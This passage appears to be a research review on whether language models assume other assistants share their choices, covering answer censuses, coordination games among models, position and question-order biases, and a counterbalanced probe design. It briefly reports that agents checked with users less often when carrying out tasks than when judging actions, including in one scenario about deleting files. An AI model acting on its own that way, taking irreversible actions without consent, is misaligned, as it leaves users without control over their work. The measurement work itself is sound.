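A model that picked "serendipity" and expected most others to do the same would also be slightly wrong, since 372 of the 816 answers (about 46%) were "serendipity". Two answers drawn at random would match about 22% of the time. The chance that both are "serendipity" is (372/816)², or about 21%, and all the other words together add about one percentage point.

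These figures depend on the wording of the question. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone, diamond's share was 88%. A projection probe should therefore use the same wording for the choice and for the guess about that choice.

### Measuring how unusual a model's answers are

To compare models, Parikh calculates the *surprisal* of each answer, which measures in bits how improbable the answer is given what the other models said:

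surprisal = −log₂[(*c* + 1) / (*n* + *v*)].

*c* is the number of times other models gave the answer, *n* is the number of answers from other models, and *v* is the number of different answers to the prompt. Adding 1 to the count keeps the probability above zero for an answer that no other model gave.

If a model picked "serendipity" in all eight runs, the other models account for 364 of the 372 uses and 808 of the 816 answers. The estimated probability is then (364 + 1)/(808 + 122), or 0.39, and the surprisal is 1.35 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. For a word that no other model gave, the probability would be 1/930 and the surprisal 9.86 bits.

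A model's score is the average over all its answers. The table gives the scores of six models and the percentage of their answers that matched the most common answer.

| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 | 45% |
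| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 27% |

The last column approximates the actual agreement needed to calculate a consensus gap, although the most common answer doesn't always have a majority. If Claude Opus 4.5 and Phi-4 always expected their own answers to be the most common, both would have a match rate of 100%, but Claude's gap would be +21 points and Phi-4's would be +73. Models that are equally likely to expect others to share their answers can therefore differ greatly in how often they are wrong.

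Some of the unusual answers come from random variation rather than a settled preference. Parikh repeated the census with the randomness setting at zero, though about half of the services hosting the models ignored the setting. In the repeat, WizardLM-2, one of the most unusual models in the main census, dropped from 3.04 bits to 0.94 and became the most conventional model.

Of the 25 models that can run with reasoning on or off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

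### When projecting would be wrong

Claude Fable 5 differs from the other models more consistently. It again named gouda in every run, bringing the total to eight out of eight, and it named mango as a fruit just as consistently. Chance variation can't explain these answers, so the cheese and fruit questions make good minority items.

About 83% of all fruit answers were "apple". Mango made up 77% of the rest, or about 13% of the total. If Claude Fable 5 assumed that most assistants would say mango, it would be badly wrong. Dawes's argument allows someone with no other evidence to guess two-thirds, but even that would be about 54 points too high.

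Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second choice too. Mango's share is one example, and mustard, which made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, is another. A model with an unusual preference may therefore match some other models, but far fewer than if it had chosen ketchup.

Such preferences can be specific to one release. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.30 bits, much closer to the other models than its predecessor was, so researchers can't assume that one version's minority items will remain so for the next.

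### Comparison with people

Models also agree with each other more than people do, at least on simple categories. Parikh compared the census with lists of category members that American undergraduates made in about 2004, counting only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories found in both studies. On average, the most common answer in a category was given by 69% of models and 36% of students. For example, 31% of students named oak first when listing trees.

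The two exceptions were naming a country and naming an occupation. Two thirds of the students named the United States, which models named twice in 820 answers. The result for occupations was nearly a tie.

Each student gave one first answer, but each model contributed up to eight, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote. On that count, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students' in the 14 categories with complete human data. The comparison is still imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could and came from a narrow group.

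A model that relied on what it had learned about people would expect roughly a third of assistants to say oak, which is more than 60 points too low. Expecting near-unanimity can be accurate for assistants, even though it would clearly overestimate agreement among people.

### Where the shared answers come from

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. They first train a base model to continue text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example replies, and later adjust it using preferences or rewards. Some developers of open models publish the model after each stage, which let Parikh check at which stage the common answers appear.

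The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the census's most common answer rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and was 57% after the two later stages. The two smaller models with published intermediate stages also changed most during fine-tuning, although one of them, Tülu 3 8B, reached only 22%.

Part of this change comes from base models learning to answer questions instead of continuing the text. To separate this from a change in which answers are most likely, Parikh looked at the probabilities that each base model gave to a short list of popular answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning therefore seems mainly to make models give already likely answers more consistently.

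By contrast, the OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after fine-tuning the word was its top choice, at 14% of answers. Later training stages reduced that share to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so its popularity doesn't simply reflect its frequency in that data. These results come from a few open models, and the leading companies' models may have reached their shared answers differently.

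If assistants learn their answers from similar text and similar example replies, one assistant's choice is good evidence of what another will choose.

### An objection to similarity scores

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers often compare them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and it approaches 1 as the texts become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues used such scores to argue that models converge on the same ideas, with 0.8 as one of their thresholds. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11.

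Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison uses too low a baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The researchers instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

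The objection weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, still two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, rather than embeddings, identify what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5% compared it to a river.

Exact matching avoids the problem because it needs no threshold. "Oak" and "elm" have related meanings and might score as similar, but the census counts them as different answers. However, exact matching works only for very short answers.

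Schaeffer and colleagues add that even identical answers need to be compared with human answers, since people would also tend to complete "as busy as a" with the same word. The student data allow this comparison for 20 of the census's 96 prompts.

### Choosing tasks and sentences

Naming a tree is very different from deciding how to help a user. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of questions or pairs of professional tasks, and each model had to pick one from each pair and start on it. The questions came mostly from Quora, and the tasks came from GDPval, a benchmark of work from different industries.

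Wang and colleagues used these choices to rank each model's preferences, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two models rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| What the models ranked | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Types of question | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 0.63 |
| Industries | 0.53 |
| Individual professional tasks | 0.46 |

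Models generally preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and scientific or technical work to real estate. They agreed less on individual items than on broad types.

A rank correlation isn't a rate of agreement, but a rough conversion is possible. If preferences follow a normal distribution, two models with a rank correlation of ρ will prefer the same one of two random items with probability

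1/2 + arcsin[2 sin(πρ/6)]/π.

This gives estimated agreement rates of about 72% for individual questions and 66% for individual tasks. A model that assumed another model shared all its task preferences would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, and choices between tasks would include many more minority items than choices between trees or tools. Wang and colleagues statistically removed the effect of option order from the preferences used in this estimate, so the models' raw choices may agree at a different rate.

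Agreement also depended on how much freedom the models had. When they could write about anything, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative in tone, according to the model that labeled them. They did different things when given free time and access to a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each of 120 web documents by importance. People had already highlighted these documents for their own purposes. The study compared each model's top fifth of sentences with equally large samples of the readers' highlights.

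In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model selects 14. Two readers share 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7. Much of the models' overlap arises because both favor sentences of similar length in similar places. That alone would give an overlap of 42.0%. The actual overlap is 62.3%, an excess of 20.3 points, or 2.8 sentences. For two readers, the excess is only 4.0 points, or 0.6 sentences.

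GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree unusually closely. The median excess across all 153 pairs of models was 9.3 points, and pairs of small models agreed about as much as readers did. The comparison also makes the models' agreement look higher relative to the readers', because the models submitted their top choices, whereas the readers' sets were random samples of everything they had highlighted. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe sampled the two leading models' choices the same way, the gap between models and readers halved. They couldn't remove the difference in instructions, since the models were told to look for important sentences and the readers were told nothing.

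Pairs of models from 2026 had a median excess of 17.8 points, compared with 5.6 for pairs from 2024. The newer group contained more leading commercial models, so age may not be the cause. Either way, a figure that was accurate for an older panel could be too low for a newer one.

### When models try to match each other

In all these studies, the models had no reason to consider what others would choose. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which models did have a reason. The author gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island", to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which now have successors. The author told them that the other players were AI models and that each model would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

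Together, the five models scored 644 points. Each match between two models earned two points, so there were 322 matches. Five models form ten pairs, so 750 matches were possible over 75 prompts, and the models matched 43% of the time.

All five gave 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. They agreed less on some prompts the author had expected to be easy. Asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok", which looks like projection but is only one answer. Some models also seem to have misread the prompts; for example, one completed "A rich man" with "and a poor man".

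The experiment didn't include the prompts without the matching instruction, so it doesn't show whether any model gave up its usual answer in order to match. The census suggests that 43% may not be much higher than agreement without that instruction. The median share for the most common answer in the census was 58%. At that share, two random answers match between 34% and 51% of the time, depending on how the remaining answers divide. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models were different.

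Aharon and colleagues ran the missing comparison using their multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. Besides the instructions to pick an answer or guess a partner's, they used a third, under which both players earned points if their answers matched. The models' basic instructions described the partner as "another LLM", so the models were guessing the answers of an AI model, not a person. The scores below are the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

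| Questions | Players | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People's scores rose by 0.73 and 0.98 when they went from picking to trying to match, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. The models already agreed fairly often, but they could still have scored higher, since perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

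One question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People gave varied answers when picking for themselves but mostly chose money when trying to match, and their score rose from 1.46 to 4.33. The models' score barely changed, from 2.80 to 2.71, and they most often chose chocolate when trying to match. The scores can't show how many individual models changed their answers.

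### Reasoning about others or shared habits

A reader of the LessWrong post argued that the matches came from "shared bias, not mutual reasoning", meaning that models trained on similar data give similar answers. The author disagreed and quoted reasoning in which Claude looked for a "Schelling point", an answer that players choose because they expect others to choose it too. The instructions hadn't used that term.

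Claude's reasoning shows that it understood the game, but doesn't show that this changed its answer. Claude might have given the same answer without thinking about the other models. The author agreed that a run without the instruction to match would be a useful baseline.

Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help OpenAI's open-weight models coordinate with a partner. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order of the list varied between runs.

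A better test gives the two players different habits that lead to different answers. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) did this by assigning professions to two copies of the same model. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon had to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, the researchers' expected answer is "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

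Most of the 14 models coordinated best when both players knew each other's profession. When only one did, they reached the expected answer in only about 20% to 30% of games. When neither did, most failed almost every time. If the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, they usually succeeded in 10% to 30% of these games. Their most common mistake was to choose the word that suited their own profession, which Rocca and colleagues call egocentric projection.

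Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, coordinating almost perfectly when at least one player knew the other's profession. It struggled only when neither did and the prompt gave no such hint. At least one model can therefore set aside its assigned perspective when it has information about its partner.

The test covered only ten scenarios, and the professions were roles, not the models' own preferences. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a paper presented at ICLR, also reports that leading models fail at simple coordination tasks, partly because they reason poorly about their partners. Models can therefore agree often on trees and tools even if they are poor at predicting what others will choose.

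## How the order of options and questions can create a false match

In Aharon and colleagues' coordination games, an OpenAI model often chose the first option listed, whatever it was. In a projection probe, a model with this habit would pick the first option both for itself and for other assistants. The answers would match even though the model had not used its own preference to guess what the others would choose.

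Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, regardless of its content. It can distort any *single-order probe*, which presents the options or the questions in only one order. Researchers usually address this by *counterbalancing*, or asking every item in each order, so that they can measure or remove the effects of position. In a projection probe, counterbalancing works only if researchers then compare the right pairs of answers.

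The order of the questions is a separate problem. A researcher can ask first for the model's own choice or for its guess about other assistants, and can ask both questions in one chat or in separate chats. Separate chats keep the first answer from influencing the second, but they don't remove position bias.

### Matches that come from option order

Suppose that on a share *L* of items, a model picks the first option in both questions, whatever the options are. On the other items, position has no influence, and the model's guess matches its choice at rate *m*. A single-order probe then shows a match rate of

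*L* + (1 − *L*)*m*.

If *L* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.6, the probe gives a match rate of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, although the model's guess matches its choice on only 60% of the items where it responds to the content.

Reversing the options in both questions doesn't remove the false match. On the position-driven items, the model switches to the other option in both questions, so its answers still match. The match rate is 76% in each order, so the average is also 76%.

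The researcher should instead compare the choice made in one order with the guess made in the other. If X comes first in one question and Y comes first in the other, a model that always picks the first option gives two different answers. The position-driven items now produce no matches, which leaves (1 − *L*)*m* = 36%. Here are the results for 100 items:

| Type of item | Number | Matches, same order | Matches, opposite orders |
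|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the first option in both questions | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Model responds to content, and its answers match | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Model responds to content, and its answers differ | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 36 |

To recover *m*, the researcher needs an estimate of *L*. Reversing the options changes the model's choice only on the position-driven items, so the share of choices that change is an estimate of *L*. If 40% change, *m* is 0.36 / (1 − 0.4) = 60%. The difference between the two match rates, 76 − 36 = 40 points, is a second estimate of *L*.

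### When the correction fails

This calculation assumes position determines the choice and the guess on the same items. Suppose position also determines the model's choice, but not its guess, on another 10 of the 100 items. Those items match half the time in either comparison. If the remaining 50 items still match at 60%, the match rates are 75% and 35%, and half of the choices flip. The formula then gives 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%, which is too high. It is safer to count matches only on items where neither the choice nor the guess flips. Here, that gives 30 matches on 50 items, or 60%.

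The calculation also assumes that the model favors the same position in both questions. If it favored the first option for its own choice and the last for its guess about other assistants, position bias would create false mismatches instead. When *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) checked for order effects, GPT-5 mini favored the first-listed answer by 15.8 points in one question format, but the last-listed answer by 12.9 and 23.3 points in two others. A probe that words its two questions differently could produce a similar reversal.

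Random variation can also look like an effect of position, since a model with no preference might pick X in one run and Y in the next. Repeated runs help to separate random choices from position effects, because a position-driven model keeps choosing the option in the same place in the list.

Even a correct estimate of *m* applies only to items where the model's choice depends on the options' content. On the other items, the model has shown no preference to project onto other assistants.

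### Why the consensus gap can be wrong in either direction

The panel's models can also have position bias, which distorts actual agreement. Suppose the match rate and actual agreement are both 60% on items where position has no influence, so the true consensus gap is zero. Suppose also that position determines some of the answers on another 40% of items, and that each option comes first equally often.

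| Answers determined by position on 40% of items | Match rate | Actual agreement | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice and its guess | 76% | 56% | +20 |
| The model's choice and the panel's choices | 56% | 76% | −20 |
| All of them | 76% | 76% | 0 |

In the first row, the panel chooses based on content, so it agrees with the model's position-driven choice about half the time, which adds 20 points to the 36 from the other items. In the second row, the model and the panel both choose the first option, but the model's guess is based on content. The same unbiased model therefore seems to overestimate agreement by 20 points in the first row and underestimate it by 20 in the second.

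When all the answers share the bias, the gap shrinks towards zero. A true gap of +15 points on the unaffected items would appear as +9 points (0.6 × 15). Averaging the results from the two orders would not correct any of these figures.

### How often models choose by position

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had to say what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A when A was heat, the correct answer, but also when A was electrical, solar or light energy. A test that only listed heat as A would have given it credit for knowing the answer.

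Other models are far less sensitive to order. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, with two answer options in each order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B changed its answer on 2.5% to 6.4% of items, depending on the category. Laya changed its answer on 22% to 33%. Von, which is insensitive to option order by design, never changed its answer.

Averages can hide changes caused by option order. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items. But using one fixed order would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, because the changes mostly canceled out. A match rate compares answers item by item, so a small average effect doesn't rule out false matches.

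*Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the rate of flips tracked the models' accuracy and uncertainty. If uncertainty makes models more sensitive to order, order may especially affect choices without a correct answer.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, wrote 18 dilemmas, mostly about work, that set one value against another, such as candor against care. Nine models answered each dilemma in Korean with a single letter, 20 times with the letters assigned one way and 20 times with them swapped. They called a dilemma locked if a model's most common answer was the same letter under both assignments, which meant its choice reversed when the letters were swapped.

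| Model | Locked dilemmas out of 18 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

Averaging the two versions hid the problem. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs of each version, so it chose each side half the time and its average looked like that of a model with evenly balanced values.

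Some of the locks could be due to chance. A model that chose at random would give the same majority letter in both versions of about 34% of dilemmas, or six out of 18. DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8 were clearly above that level, but Won and colleagues consider the result for Claude Sonnet 5 undetermined.

The models weren't asked to guess what other assistants would choose. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 had been asked, and on the 11 dilemmas where it chose the same letter in both option orders, it had also guessed that letter in both orders. Suppose also that its guess had matched its own choice on 60% of the other seven dilemmas. Asking both questions with the options in the same order would have given a match rate of 84%. Comparing its choice in one order with its guess in the reverse order would have given 23%.

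The number of locks also depended on how the researchers accessed the models and whether the models could reason. Claude Opus 4.8 locked on 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, seven through its API, and four with reasoning enabled. Claude Sonnet 5 locked on nine, five and three. DeepSeek locked on 18 without reasoning and four with it. A projection probe that lets a model reason before making its own choice but requires an immediate guess about other assistants' choices could therefore have a different position bias in each question.

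However, a model doesn't always need to reason to avoid locking. Claude Opus 5, tested later on English versions of the dilemmas, locked on at most one dilemma at each effort setting, including two settings at which it never reasoned. In Korean, with reasoning enabled, it locked on three.

In these tests, a model might favor a letter rather than a place in the list. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter matters more, but notes that researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. The correction above works in both cases, as long as each letter always appears in the same place. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can see only a model's text answers.

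### An earlier answer in the same chat

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes another case in which question order affected people's answers. A 1997 Gallup poll asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said he was honest and 60% said Gore was. When the Gore question came first, 57% said Clinton was honest and 68% said Gore was.

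The ratings changed with the order of the questions, but about the same share of people gave different answers about the two men, 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The match rate was therefore about 78% in both orders. Roughly the same pattern holds across 72 sets of human data.

Kang asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, 18 pairs of questions in both orders, leaving the first answer in the chat. Reversing the order changed the chance that the two answers differed by more than two percentage points for 13 of the 18 pairs, and by 98 points for one pair. In a projection probe, an effect that large could turn a near-perfect match rate into almost no matches.

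These results come from only one model. It gave most of its answers with a probability close to 100%, so its results often jumped from one extreme to the other. The order effects also depended on which letter was assigned to which answer. For one pair of questions, the effects on the two answers added up to 156 points with one assignment of letters and only five with the other.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of the earlier answer in 22 open-weight models. The study used 3,600 ordered pairs of related questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how the probabilities for the second answer changed.

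Changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The second answer did not always move towards the first, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did so for only 19% of pairs. Some opposite movements may be reasonable. For example, calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

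The instructions also affected how often the second answer moved towards the first. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this happened in 12% of pairs when it played a survey respondent and 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. Asking both questions in one chat could therefore raise or lower the match rate, depending on the model and the prompt.

For a projection probe, let Δ be the probability that the model guesses X after choosing X, minus the probability that it guesses X after choosing Y. If the model chooses each option half the time, its match rate is 50% + Δ/2. The match rate is therefore 58.5% if the earlier answer shifts the guess towards it by 17 points, and 41.5% if it shifts the guess away by the same amount.

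Δ is also the relative measure of false consensus. Choi and colleagues calculated it after supplying the model's choice themselves. Armstrong intervened in the same way, but with questions unrelated to other people's choices. The differences in Choi's study may therefore come partly from a general influence of earlier answers rather than from a belief about peers. Neither study shows how large this influence is when a model generates the first answer itself.

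Asking for the guess first would only reverse the problem, because the guess could then influence the choice. Separate chats avoid both effects.

### Differences in wording and available answers

Even in separate chats, differences between the two questions may change the answers. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studies when AI agents act immediately and when they check with the user, a choice much like whether to ask which table to fix. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent must decide whether it may delete one permanently.

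Ten models judged 48 scenarios in five formats: the original menu of four responses, the same menu with the order of options balanced, a concise version, a version worded like a policy, and an open-ended question. The largest change in how often a model chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for gpt-oss-20B. The policy wording caused the largest change in eight models and the open-ended format in the other two. Balancing the option order brought every model's answers closer to those of three human annotators, though only slightly for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

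All ten models also chose to ask less often when carrying out tasks than when judging actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of tasks by asking the user something. The two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally could not identify the cause.

This is a problem for projection probes because the best way to measure a model's choice is to give it the task and see what it does, while its guess about others has to be an answer to a question. If the model pictures other assistants answering a multiple-choice question, it may overestimate how often they ask for permission. The question should therefore describe the task as the panel receives it, including the available tools and the chance to ask for permission.

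The available answers can also affect how closely two sets of responses match. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when both parts offered only two options, and at about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "depends". When both parts allowed these answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, partly because they gave so many neutral answers that few clear choices remained.

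Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings. In a projection probe, counting neutral answers as matches would create another kind of false match. If a model answered "depends" to both questions on 40% of items, those items would add 40 percentage points to its match rate, and comparing opposite option orders would not remove these matches. Researchers should report these items separately.

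### A probe that controls for order

A sound probe would work as follows:

1. Ask for the model's own choice and its guess about others in separate new chats, with the same options and the same opportunity to reason.
2. Ask each question with the options in both orders, several times per order.
3. Record both the option chosen and its position. Count refusals separately, because in Won and colleagues' study an early version of the scoring extracted letters from refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 and produced a false lock.
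4. Compare choices with guesses from the opposite order as well as the same order. A large difference between the two match rates is a sign of position bias.
5. Test the panel in both orders too, and combine each panel model's answers across orders before finding the majority. A model that always picks the first option then counts as undecided.
6. Calculate the match rate and actual agreement on the same items, using those on which the model's choice and guess both survive the reversal. Report how many items this leaves out.

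The last step limits the result to choices where the model has a clear preference. The panel may also agree more often on those items, so the consensus gap could differ for closer decisions.

A model that estimates a percentage doesn't have to pick an option when guessing how other assistants would choose. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) similarly asked models to rate two persuasive messages separately instead of choosing the better one. But a percentage estimate may still depend on which option the question names first, so the order needs counterbalancing here too.

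With 100 items, two questions, two orders and five runs of each, the probe takes 2,000 chats for the tested model. A panel of ten other models adds 10,000, because each must make its own choices in both orders. Five runs per order are enough to detect a strong position bias, since a model choosing at random would pick the same letter in all ten runs on about 0.2% of items. But the random model's most common letter would be the same in both orders half the time, so the researcher should compare the full counts, not just the majorities.
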